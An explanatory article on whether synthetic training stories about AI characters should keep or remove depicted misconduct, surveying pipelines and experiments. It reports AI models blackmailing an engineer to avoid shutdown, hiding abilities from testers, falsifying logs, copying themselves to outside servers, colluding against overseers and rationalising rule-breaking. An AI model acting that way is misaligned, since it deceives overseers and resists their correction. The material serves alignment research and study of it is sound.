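# Keeping or removing AI misconduct in synthetic training stories

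## How stories about AI characters are made and screened for training

A synthetic story is a fictional narrative that a language model writes for use as training text. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and a few research groups have produced thousands of such stories. Most are about AI characters who behave well, and the developers hope that a model trained on them will behave well too. But stories need conflict, and in stories about AI the conflict often comes from an AI's misconduct. Misconduct here means an act by an AI character, such as deceiving its overseers, that breaks the standard of conduct the developer wants the stories to teach. Before training starts, developers must decide what to do with stories that contain misconduct. They can delete all of them, or keep the ones in which somebody recognizes, resists or punishes the misconduct.

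### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually follows in the training text.

Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the longest, uses general text, mostly from the web, and produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but has no settled character. Midtraining is a shorter stage on selected text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, first with example conversations and later with reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts it towards the high-scoring ones. For example, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens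 of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and better documents, and finally on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer. When they added synthetic documents about AIs throughout the first two stages, these made up about 1% of the text.

Synthetic document fine-tuning is further training on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents, with the aim of changing what a model believes or expects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models hold facts implanted this way, and found that the belief was often genuine but not always. Synthetic document fine-tuning differs from midtraining more in timing and purpose than in procedure. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on documents about compassion for animals and describe their midtraining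 as mechanically equivalent to synthetic document fine-tuning.

Developers usually train models on such documents before post-training, because the documents can change what a model learns from later examples. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment in which Chloe Li and colleagues at the Anthropic Fellows Program fine-tuned two copies of a model on the same examples of cheese preferences. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. After fine-tuning, the first copy leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, while the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion.

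In *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of Anthropic's safety training, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue that a story's narrator can describe a character's reasons and inner state along with the character's actions. Memos and articles mostly lack this, and a conversation transcript, with its alternating turns, leaves less room for it.

### Why fiction about AIs might affect an AI

The theory behind the practice treats an AI assistant as something like a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a base model has to represent characters in order to continue stories about them. If Linda asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, the model has to represent what he wants and what he would do about it. On this account, the model learns many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and post-training selects and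 refines one of them, the Assistant. Because the Assistant is an AI, the model fills it in using the AI characters in its training text, many of which are villains, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, then let the model continue. It wrote that its goal was making paperclips, a stock motive in writing about AI takeover. The researchers find it very hard to imagine any part of post-training rewarding that goal. Because the opening phrase strongly suggested a villain, the example shows that the model can produce the stereotype, but not how often it does so unprompted.

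A less contrived case comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. They attribute this to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of the safety data was chat, while the tests had the model acting on its own with tools. In their account, because safety training covered so little of this kind of situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories tend to go. In one test, on sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. That fits the explanation, though the rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude.

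Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model associates with AI characters before post-training. More exactly, they define it as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours from which the model draws when prompted to act as a given persona, where "aligned" means in keeping with what the developers intend. If the text the model learned this prior from is largely about machines that lie and seize power, the prior will favour misaligned behaviour.

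The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that models trained on accounts of misbehaving AIs come to misbehave themselves. Tice and colleagues take the name from Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, whose 2025 essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* urged laboratories to test for the effect and act quickly if they found it. The hypothesis requires that models can learn behavior from descriptions alone, and there is good evidence that they can. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had not trained on any examples of Pangolin doing so. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported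 a similar effect, which they called preliminary, from documents that discuss Claude's tendency to game its training rewards but never demonstrate it.

It is less certain how much the effect matters in a finished assistant. Turner himself called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Tice and colleagues found support for it in their small models, in what they call the first controlled study. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether such training survives different kinds of post-training.

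### One pipeline, step by step

Kutasov and colleagues publish much of the method for making one of Anthropic's document sets. The set is meant to teach Claude the company's constitution, a long text that sets out how Claude should think, behave and rank its goals. The documents imitate material from the internet and include stories about well-behaved AIs among many other kinds of text.

Every step includes the same preamble, about a page of instructions explaining the project's purpose to the generating model. Under these instructions, the documents should suit a world in which Anthropic has published its constitution. They should look realistic without inventing facts about real people or events, and their tone should vary, with some criticizing the constitution. The preamble also prohibits examples of models acting against the constitution, because a model might learn to act that way from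 them.

Claude then generates about a hundred document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for scepticism about AI progress. The aim is variety, because a model given the same request ten thousand times tends to write the same few documents. Anthropic also lists surnames that the drafts may not use, including Chen and Johnson.

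Claude drafts one or more documents for each subtype, with the full constitution in its context. A blog post may quote the constitution, but a science fiction story should not mention it.

A new instance of Claude then receives the draft and the constitution. It lists where the draft departs from the constitution, then writes an improved version, or copies the draft unchanged if it finds nothing to fix. Its instructions are to improve even a badly misaligned draft as much as it can, because a later step will remove whatever is still unacceptable.

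In that last step, a model scores each document for consistency with the constitution, and Anthropic keeps only those that score well. A model that passes or rejects stories is called a judge.

Simpler methods exist. For an earlier experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave a base model a single prompt to continue. It contained the constitution, followed by a statement that Claude had been asked for stories about superintelligent AI, a title and a word count. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron Silverbook describes a corpus of 5,000 generated novels from his project Hyperstition AI, which borrowed existing plots because models produced shapeless books when they invented their own. Chatbots wrote about 2,000 of the plot outlines by summarizing well-known fiction in the public domain, and the other 3,000 came from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries. Silverbook added three random storytelling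 conventions to each outline for novelty. One of the novels is a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion who does not turn evil.

### Where stories disappear

A pipeline like Anthropic's can exclude stories with misconduct at the prompt, during the rewrite or at the final filter, but only the final filter leaves rejected stories to count.

A ban on AI misconduct in the generation prompts can prevent stories about it from being written. If the ban appears at every step, the model is unlikely to propose "courtroom drama about an AI that lied" as a document subtype, and if it does, the draft will probably avoid the lie. Silverbook's novels also fix the companion's good character at the prompt stage. Tice and colleagues went further and specified the AI's decisive act in advance. For each of 2,671 test scenarios, they generated thousands of documents in which an AI takes the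 aligned option and thousands more in which it takes the misaligned one.

It is harder to tell what the rewrite changes. A reviser told to make a document as aligned as possible can easily fix a story in which an AI character lies by making the character honest. The number of documents stays the same, but any character who was meant to discover the lie now has nothing to discover. Kutasov and colleagues do not say how often this happens, and finding out would require comparing drafts with rewrites. Rewriting can have a large effect. When they dropped a similar rewrite from a different dataset, of conversations in which Claude gives ethical advice, the rate of misbehaviour in their tests rose about nineteenfold.

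The judge at the final filter evaluates the whole story, including the ending, so it can in principle distinguish a story in which a lie is excused from one in which it is punished. No one outside Anthropic knows whether the company's judge does this, because Kutasov and colleagues publish the instructions for drafting and rewriting but not for scoring, and they give no figure for rejected documents.

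A developer therefore cannot allow more misconduct in the stories by loosening the final filter alone. If the preamble forbids misconduct and the reviser edits it out, almost none will remain by the time the stories reach the filter.

### The falsified log

The choice is easiest to see in a single invented story.

An AI runs the refrigeration in a vaccine warehouse. One night a compressor fails and the warehouse warms for three hours. The AI restarts the compressor and then overwrites the temperature log so that the night looks normal. A second AI, which checks the warehouse's electricity bills, notices that the compressor drew no power during those hours and tells the manager. The manager destroys the batch and takes the refrigeration AI out of service.

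A strict screen removes every story in which an AI commits misconduct, including this one, in which an AI falsifies a record that people rely on to oversee it. A lenient screen removes only stories that present the misconduct as acceptable, excuse it or let it pass without comment. It keeps this story because the billing AI reports the act and the refrigeration AI loses its post over it. The story is an example of condemned misconduct, which means that the narrator, a character or the outcome marks the act as wrong.

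Small changes to the plot make the two screens agree. If the billing AI notices the gap and says nothing, the vaccines turn out to be fine, and the story ends there, both screens delete it. If instead the refrigeration AI considers overwriting the log, thinks about who will receive the vaccines, and wakes the manager, both screens keep the story because no AI in it has done anything wrong. Many of the good-AI documents that Tice and colleagues generated describe a refused temptation like this one. The screens disagree only about stories in which an AI commits the misconduct and the story then presents it as wrong.

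People who favour the strict screen worry about the alignment prior. A model may learn from any story in which an AI falsifies a log that this is what AIs do, even if the story ends badly for the AI. Supporters of the lenient screen are concerned that the model would know less about wrongdoing and how to correct it. Some readers of Turner's essay similarly objected that an AI meant to help make other AIs safe must know how they go wrong.

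## Deciding which kinds of misconduct a story may show

Neither AI in the story of the falsified log has a name. Suppose the developer is training a model called Claude. If the refrigeration AI bears that name, the story is about Claude falsifying a record. If the billing AI bears it, the story is about Claude catching another machine doing so. Both versions show condemned misconduct, so a strict screen deletes both and a lenient screen keeps both, although they describe Claude in opposite ways. A written rule for the judge needs finer distinctions than these, and four questions supply most of them:

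1. Does the act occur, or does someone only imagine, request or refuse it?
2. Who commits it: the developer's own model under its own name, another real model, or an invented AI?
3. Who condemns it: the narrator, a character, the outcome, or nobody?
4. Does the condemnation come before the act or after it?

### What the questions separate

An AI that only imagines an act, or refuses a user's request for it, has committed no misconduct. Attempts are harder to classify. If the refrigeration AI tries to overwrite the log and finds the file locked, the record stays accurate, but the AI has still tried to deceive the people who oversee it. Most standards of conduct would count that as misconduct. The rule should cover attempts explicitly, because two judges could reasonably disagree about them.

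Evidence from transcripts, though not from stories, suggests that a refusal teaches more when the character explains it. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining a chance to do wrong. The situations closely resembled those in their tests, yet the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated responses under added instructions, the best of which told the AI to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and act openly. These responses contained more explicit ethical reasoning, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. A judge that checks only whether misconduct occurs will not detect whether the character explains a refusal.

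Screening stories only for misconduct by AI characters may be too narrow, because stories about human misconduct can also damage the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them (1.7%), the helper gives good advice until the other person insults him, then switches to subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. After this training, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations. The researchers did not vary whether anyone in the stories objected to the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether condemnation would have helped.

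Characters influence the assistant more when they resemble it. In another experiment in the same paper, half the stories had a helpful, polite character and half had a dismissive one, each with a harmless quirk, such as talking about bees when told not to do something. The trained assistant, this time Kimi-K2.6, showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When both characters were polite but one gave help and the other asked for it, the gap was smaller, roughly 30% to 20%. In both experiments the researchers trained finished assistants to write the stories in response to a user's request, which is quite different from midtraining. But they largely reproduced the preference for similar characters in a base model trained directly on the stories.

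Deciding who condemns an act takes some interpretation. An outcome counts as condemnation only if the story connects it to the act. If the manager scraps the refrigeration AI to save money and never learns about the log, nobody has condemned the act. Narrators can also take sides without saying so. *Story Imprinting* describes a third experiment, using stories in which a character gives good advice about spreadsheets while body language hints at pleasure or distaste. Two judges removed every story whose narration stated the preference outright. The trained assistant still chose spreadsheet work over emotional support 66% of the time after stories that hinted at pleasure, 43% after neutral narration, and 16% after stories that hinted at distaste. Liking spreadsheets is very different from approving of a crime, but a judge that looks only for explicit approval could miss an attitude that the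 model then learns.

A story can condemn misconduct before or after it happens. A narrator can announce on the first page that the refrigeration AI is about to betray people who trust it, or the reader may learn only at the end that anybody objects. The order may matter because the model cannot use a later verdict when it predicts the act. The AI may also tell itself that overwriting the log would be wrong and then overwrite it. Such a story begins like one in which the AI resists temptation, so the judge has to read on to tell them apart.

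### Six plots

The vaccine warehouse can supply an example of each common plot.

| Plot | Does the act occur? | Who commits it? | Who condemns it, and when? | Strict screen | Lenient screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday help: the AI plans the week's deliveries | There is no misconduct | Nobody | Nobody needs to | Keeps | Keeps |
| Refused temptation: the AI considers overwriting the log, then wakes the manager | Only in thought | Nobody | The AI itself, before acting | Keeps | Keeps |
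| Another AI exposed: the billing AI, as main character, reports the refrigeration AI | Yes | A secondary AI character | The main character, after | Deletes | Keeps |
| Own slip admitted and repaired: the AI overwrites the log, then confesses and restores the readings | Yes | The main character | The same character, after | Deletes | Keeps |
| Crime punished: the AI overwrites the log, and the manager finds out and removes it | Yes | The main character | The manager and the outcome, after | Deletes | Keeps |
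| Misconduct unremarked: the AI overwrites the log and the story ends | Yes | The main character | Nobody | Deletes | Deletes |

A developer can treat the three disputed plots differently. It could keep stories in which the main character exposes another AI and delete those in which the main character does wrong. It could also allow minor mistakes that the character corrects while excluding serious crimes. These policies need a judge that records its answers separately, because a single verdict of "condemned" would apply to all three plots.

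Even a strict screen should keep a story in which an AI misreads a sensor, notices the error and corrects the figure, because that is an honest mistake. Hiding the error would be misconduct. Some of the stories that Kutasov and colleagues generated were meant to show an AI managing self-criticism well, and such a character usually needs something to criticize itself for. A judge that treats every error as misconduct would remove many of these stories.

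A story about an AI whose misconduct is exposed may give the well-behaved AI only a small part. Tice and colleagues added good AIs to 5,219 public-domain stories and tested these together with other fiction in which the good AI was often not the main character. This fiction improved their models much less than their synthetic documents about AIs making decisions did. The documents were also denser with statements about how an AI should behave, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving the good AI a larger part. Still, a developer who keeps exposure plots has reason to tell them from the perspective of the AI that exposes the misconduct.

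### A charming villain and a useful lie

Two kinds of story do not fit neatly into the table. In one, the plot punishes a villain whom the narrator admires. For example, the refrigeration AI might be the cleverest character in the warehouse. The narrator relishes its elegant forgery and portrays the billing AI as a dull clerk, but the manager shuts the villain down on the last page. The outcome condemns the misconduct while the narrator approves of it, so the definition of a lenient screen gives conflicting answers.

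The narrator's attitude towards the misconduct should probably decide whether a story may show it. That attitude can affect every page, while the punishment may take up one paragraph, and the spreadsheet experiment suggests that models learn attitudes from narration alone. Charming characters add to the risk, since the assistant picked up more from polite, helpful characters than from dismissive ones. A developer could still permit villains with attractive qualities as long as the narrator does not admire the misconduct, though a judge may find that distinction hard to apply consistently.

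In the other kind of story, an AI breaks a rule to prevent harm and is praised for it. For example, a driver arrives at night to collect vaccines for a clinic. The refrigeration AI warns him that they have warmed and spoiled, but he ignores the warning. The AI then falsely tells him that the road is flooded, and he leaves without the vaccines. In the morning, the manager thanks the AI for lying.

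Whether the AI has committed misconduct here depends on the standard of conduct. If the standard allows a lie that protects patients, there is no misconduct and both screens keep the story. If it forbids all lies, the story shows misconduct that a character approves, and both screens delete it. Since both screens give the same result in each case, the developer has to decide what the stories should teach about exceptions.

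Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied what happens when later training rewards a model for breaking its rules. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with five rules: be honest, avoid harm, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. One version allows no exceptions, however compelling the argument, and only OpenAI may amend the rules. Under that version, the lie to the driver would be misconduct.

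The instructions that worked best for Kutasov and colleagues support the same conclusion. They told the AI to oppose deception and, if it thought a rule was unjust, to argue loudly for changing it but leave the final decision to humans. A writer who follows them can keep most of the drama by having the AI keep calling the manager until she wakes up and stops the driver.

Praised rule-breaking also calls for caution because stories in which a good excuse earns thanks might encourage models to argue that their rules do not apply. Khursheed and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, and models that had learned the constitution came to give such answers too. In 92% of those cases the models reasoned that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is only a small weapon. After the same reinforcement learning, the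 original model reasoned this way for 34% of its harmful answers. The link to stories is a guess, since Khursheed and colleagues did not train on stories of this kind.

### Two written rules

Anthropic and Khursheed et al. have each published a rule about what a synthetic document may show an AI doing. Both rules apply to other kinds of documents as well as fiction.

Anthropic states its ban in its pipeline's preamble. If a document quotes Claude "(or another real AI model)" or summarizes what the model said, the quoted content must agree fully with the constitution. The next sentence more broadly rules out "any examples of models behaving in a way that is misaligned", because models could learn that this is how they behave.

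The wording does not settle whether the ban covers invented AIs. If the broader sentence only explains the requirement about quotations, "models" means Claude and other real systems, and the story about the falsified log is allowed as long as its AIs are fictional. If the sentence is a separate rule, it can cover any AI character, and the story is forbidden. Anthropic's other instructions somewhat favour the wider reading, because the preamble recommends stories about AIs that behave in line with the constitution and the reviser must make every draft as aligned as possible. But a story about a good AI exposing a bad one is also about an AI that behaves well. Without a brief clarification about invented AIs, Claude has to decide when it drafts and revises, and different instances may decide differently.

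Khursheed and colleagues wrote a more detailed rule for documents about ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the documents using a pipeline adapted from Chloe Li and colleagues. The planned types included evaluation reports, forum discussions and narrative accounts. One document is written like a customer-support reply, assuring someone that ChatGPT's fixed preference in cheese is not a bug.

A judge receives each document with the constitution and one claim about ChatGPT's character. It decides whether the document materially conveys the claim and whether everything the document attributes to ChatGPT is consistent with the constitution. A document fails if ChatGPT actually acts against the constitution, even if the writer calls the act a failure or a misalignment. A document may include hypothetical violations, users' requests for violations, statements of what ChatGPT should avoid, and criticism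 of ChatGPT. The judge is told to ignore genre, so a short story in which ChatGPT lies fails just as an incident report would.

The consistency test is strict about ChatGPT's own acts, and a document also fails if it gives ChatGPT a motive that the constitution does not support. A story in which a user asks ChatGPT to falsify a log and ChatGPT declines would pass. A story in which ChatGPT longs to falsify the log but resists would probably fail, although no misconduct occurs. Writers of stories about refused temptation would need to place the temptation in the situation or the user's request, not in ChatGPT's desires.

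The judge hardly scrutinizes other AIs, because it considers only how the document portrays ChatGPT. The story about the falsified log fails if ChatGPT is the refrigeration AI, but it can pass as an example of honesty if ChatGPT is the billing AI. If neither AI is ChatGPT, the story fails because it shows nothing about ChatGPT's character.

After filtering, Khursheed and colleagues trained on 25 million tokens (about 13,000 to 14,300 documents) for each of three versions of the constitution. They do not report how many documents the judge rejected. The number may have been small, because the drafting prompts already asked for documents showing that ChatGPT has the traits in its constitution.

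Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on the documents, then on example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded following the constitution. The resulting models nearly always preferred the listed cheeses and American companies. They gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, compared with 8.1% for the original model. But in a version of the tests that include the blackmail scenario, two of the three models took harmful actions in 9.6% and 6.5% of samples, compared with 2.4% for the original. The researchers did not test the filter separately from the rest of the training, so these figures are no evidence for or against deleting condemned misconduct.

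### Why both rules depend on whose conduct it is

Both rules are for training meant to teach a model how a particular assistant behaves. A document that reports a lie by ChatGPT and calls it disgraceful contains two claims: that ChatGPT lied, and that the lie was wrong. A model might learn the first claim whether or not it learns the second, just as statements about Pangolin taught a model to answer in German under that name. A user's request for a lie contains no claim about what ChatGPT did, and a story about an invented AI contains none directly.

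Rules of this kind work well if the model keeps its own character apart from the others, but there are signs that it does so only partly. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly even under its own name, though less badly than under other names. Kutasov and colleagues also use stories about AIs in general because they expect good conduct by those characters to improve Claude's. If good conduct carries over from an invented AI, bad conduct may too. Anthropic's reason for its rule therefore applies to invented AIs to some degree, however one reads the rule's wording.

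A model can also retain what it learns about characters unlike itself. In *Story Imprinting*, the assistant mostly showed the helpful character's quirk, but when the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk became more common than the helpful character's. If misconduct works the same way, stories about a cold, scheming AI could leave the assistant's ordinary behavior mostly unchanged but still influence how it acts when a user or operator asks it to play such a character.

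In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) generated stories about a generic AI character who follows Claude's constitution. They filtered out any text that mentioned Claude or Anthropic and any story that named another real AI product, so a rule about the conduct of real models would not apply to any of these stories. Instead, they had a model score each story from 0 to 10 for consistency with the constitution. This single score does not record which character did wrong or who objected.

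When characters are unnamed, the developer must decide which one the model is most likely to take as its counterpart. The obvious candidate is a polite, helpful character, whether human or AI, but resemblance can also depend on incidental details. In one set of stories in *Story Imprinting*, the helpers differed only in the university named on objects such as a mug. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of helpers from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and those of the others in 21.7%. A judge cannot be expected to foresee such effects, so a cautious rule would apply the strict screen to every character who serves as a helper or adviser, and allow condemned misconduct only in characters who clearly play another role.

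## What experiments with stories of good and bad AIs have found

Letting a villain misbehave but not a helper is a sensible precaution, but it relies on a guess about what a model learns from each. Three groups of researchers have run relevant experiments. All three trained models on documents about AIs that behave well, and two also trained models on documents about AIs that behave badly. None compared stories that passed a strict screen with stories that passed a lenient one, so any conclusion about misconduct that a story condemns is an inference, and its strength depends on what the documents in each experiment contained.

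### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues trained four main versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model, changing only the text about AI. They trained the unfiltered version on ordinary web text, including writing about AIs, and removed nearly all of that writing for the filtered version. The other two versions used the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, one with documents in which an AI takes a misaligned action (bad-AI documents) and the other with documents in which an AI takes the aligned action (good-AI documents).

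The researchers then asked each version 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 had written from material on AI risk. Each question describes a situation and offers the AI two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals the developers specified, or make it loyal to the AI's own values while it appears to follow the specification. The misaligned action usually has a practical benefit, such as more resources or escape from a shutdown.

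Of these questions, 2,671 come from articles, essays and podcasts, and the synthetic documents describe situations like those in these questions. The other 1,503 come from a textbook. The researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so these test whether a model applies what it has learned to new situations. The researchers averaged the answers over eight versions of the prompt, because small models can favour an option merely for its position.

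The table below gives the share of misaligned choices, rounded to whole percentages. It includes extra versions for which the researchers added the synthetic documents only late in training. For each of these, they used about 500 million tokens of the documents, either during midtraining or in a short additional stage afterward.

| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training, article questions | Before post-training, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
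|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Almost none | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Ordinary, plus bad-AI documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Ordinary, plus bad-AI documents in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Ordinary, plus bad-AI documents at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Ordinary, plus good-AI documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Ordinary, plus good-AI documents in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 24% |
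| Ordinary, plus good-AI documents at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |
| Almost none, plus good-AI documents throughout | 4% | 4% | 16% |
| Almost none, plus good-AI documents in midtraining | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Almost none, plus good-AI documents at the end | 3% | 2% | 12% |

Removing text about AI lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on the article questions and from 40% to 22% on the textbook questions. This result does not directly test a strict screen for misconduct, because the filter matched words without judging how a document portrayed AI. It dropped every document that mentioned HAL 9000, OpenAI or large language models, and every document that contained both a term for an intelligent machine and a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including a news report on a public discussion about military uses of AI. It would also catch a plot summary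 of *2001* that named HAL 9000, even though an astronaut disconnects HAL before the end. The result therefore shows what happens when a model sees almost nothing about AI, whether good, bad or neutral, which is a much larger loss than removing condemned misconduct from a set of stories.

The filtered model also seems to have learned less about how an AI should behave. On a personality test, it scored higher than the unfiltered model on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and its scores were closer to random guessing. Tice and colleagues think it had a poor idea of what an "AI system" would do. Most of these personality differences disappeared after post-training.

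Adding bad-AI documents throughout training raised misaligned choices slightly on the article questions, from 45% to 51%, and did not change them on the textbook questions. The same quantity of good-AI documents reduced misaligned choices by about six times as much as the bad-AI documents had raised them, and the improvement extended fully to the textbook questions.

The bad-AI documents increased misaligned choices far more when they were added late in training. Adding them in midtraining alone raised misaligned choices to 67% and 60%, and adding them at the very end raised them to 74% and 68%, although these versions had about a tenth as much synthetic text as the version that had it throughout. These late results are more relevant than the 51% to a developer who adds stories to a finished base model.

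### Whether the bad-AI documents condemn the act

The late results would be a serious warning against a lenient screen if the documents mostly condemned the misconduct, but weaker evidence if the documents mostly excused it, because a lenient screen would have deleted them anyway.

The good-AI and bad-AI documents came from the same instructions, which did not specify approval or disapproval of the AI's action. The generating model received a question, the action the AI takes, the action it rejects and a genre, such as a research paper or a film summary. It had to explain how and why the AI acted, and why the AI would not do the other thing. Any approval or disapproval therefore came from the generating model and the genre.

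Tice and colleagues print a sample of the bad-AI documents in each of six genres, and the samples differ in how they present the AI's conduct. In a textbook chapter, an AI hides its abilities during a safety test. The narrator presents this as a cautionary case study, denies endorsing deception and promises to discuss safeguards. In a research paper, an AI that checks code finds a security hole and reports the code as safe. The narrator treats this as a failure that better design could prevent. In a news article, an AI joins other AIs in a plan to deceive their human overseers, and the scientists call for stronger protections. A judge with a lenient rule would probably keep all three, because the narrator or a character marks the conduct as a problem.

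The thriller would probably fail. Its heroine, an AI called Nysa, also hides her abilities from her testers, and the narrator presents this as patience and good sense. Nysa wants to stay trusted so she can do useful work later. The film summary is harder to classify. An AI leaves a worrying pattern out of a report on its own reasoning because a full account might get it shut down, and viewers are meant to decide whether the omission was wrong. In the last sample, a lecturer describes an AI that exploits a weak safeguard to influence its own future versions. He explains its motives at length and mentions only in passing that reporting the weakness would have respected the developers' wishes.

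The paper shortens these samples, and some of the missing endings may condemn misconduct that the printed passages excuse. Nobody has counted how many of the documents condemn it. These samples suggest that the bad-AI set contains both condemned misconduct and misconduct that a lenient screen would remove, and the set's effects could come from either.

The documents also differ from most stories that a lenient screen would keep. Much of each one gives reasons for doing wrong and for rejecting the honest alternative. In the printed passages, no AI regrets its act and nobody reverses the damage. In the story of the falsified log, by contrast, the billing AI does the right thing and the manager destroys the spoiled batch. A model could learn something useful from that story that it could not learn from most of the bad-AI documents.

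The good-AI documents also contain misconduct, though many of them describe an AI refusing temptation. In one printed lecture, the AI declines a foreign government's offer of computing power, but it has already copied itself to outside servers, which the lecture treats as background. In the good-AI thriller, an AI has escaped human control. It considers neutralizing its creators, decides to reflect on its values instead, and never tells anyone that it is free. A careful judge applying a strict screen would probably delete the lecture and might well delete the thriller.

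Two samples out of six are too few for an estimate, but they show that the most beneficial documents in the study could contain some misconduct. They only weakly support keeping misconduct that the story condemns, because neither sample condemns the earlier act and the researchers never tested a cleaner version.

### The odd result after post-training

All versions then went through the same post-training. Its safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests from users, and few involved deceiving overseers or trying to gain power. After post-training, the advantage of the good-AI documents was smaller but remained. The model trained on these documents throughout made misaligned choices 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9% and 34%.

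The model trained on bad-AI documents throughout ended at 27%, below both the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to undesirable behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, and they cite earlier research on toxic text that found something similar. If they are right, exposure to misconduct during training makes a model easier to correct, which is roughly what supporters of a lenient screen believe.

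There are reasons not to rely on this result. The models that had bad-AI documents only in midtraining or at the end finished at 45% and 46%, well above the unfiltered model. If exposure to these documents made models easier to correct, these models should have benefited too, since they went through the same post-training. The explanation could still hold if the exposure must come early, but then a developer who trains on stories late would gain nothing from it.

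The decline also began before post-training. During the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the model with bad-AI documents throughout became substantially less misaligned, although the proportion of those documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues could not explain this and found no obvious mistake in their setup. Chance may have played a part, because they trained each version only once, at a cost of about $35,000, and so could not measure how much two runs on the same data would differ. Their margins of error cover only variation from the wording of the questions.

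A model can also reach a low score without the good-AI documents. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size that was not trained on them, made misaligned choices 17% of the time, and 8% when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. It had better training in general, so ordinary improvements in training can apparently achieve as much on these questions as the documents do.

A further experiment tested how the four main versions respond to harmful training. The researchers fine-tuned each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Training of this kind can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. All four versions showed the effect, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Neither the good-AI nor the bad-AI documents gave any protection, which is weak evidence against the idea that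 knowledge of misconduct makes a model harder to corrupt.

### Removing bad AIs when good ones are present

The comparison closest to the developer's choice is in an appendix. Tice and colleagues added documents about good AIs to ordinary web text, which includes stories of AIs that kill people, and to filtered text. The models in each pair are trained on the same good examples, and only the surrounding text about AI differs.

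Filtering helped a little before post-training. It cut misaligned choices on the article questions from 9% to 4% when good-AI documents were used throughout, but when they were used only at the end, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one, at 3% against 1%. After post-training, the filtered model did better by three or four percentage points in two of the three pairs and worse by two in the third. Tice and colleagues conclude that the benefit does not justify the effort of filtering or the risk of losing useful text. They suggest that a developer might do best to add good examples, put existing discussion of misalignment into context, and remove only especially harmful material.

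This is reasonable evidence that a model can still behave well after training on a good deal of text about bad AIs, if it also trains on many focused examples of good ones. It is less informative about synthetic stories, because the filter removed web pages of every kind, including many that describe no misconduct, while a screen removes plots that a developer has chosen as lessons. The good-AI documents also closely resembled the test questions, so little else may have affected the results.

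The same study gives a reason to doubt that stories would work as well, because its fiction helped the model much less than the good-AI documents did. That fiction included the rewritten public-domain classics, which totaled about 880 million tokens and averaged the length of a long novel, and 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity named with a special token reserved for it. Tice and colleagues suggest that a small model may not be able to apply lessons from gentle plots to high-stakes decisions.

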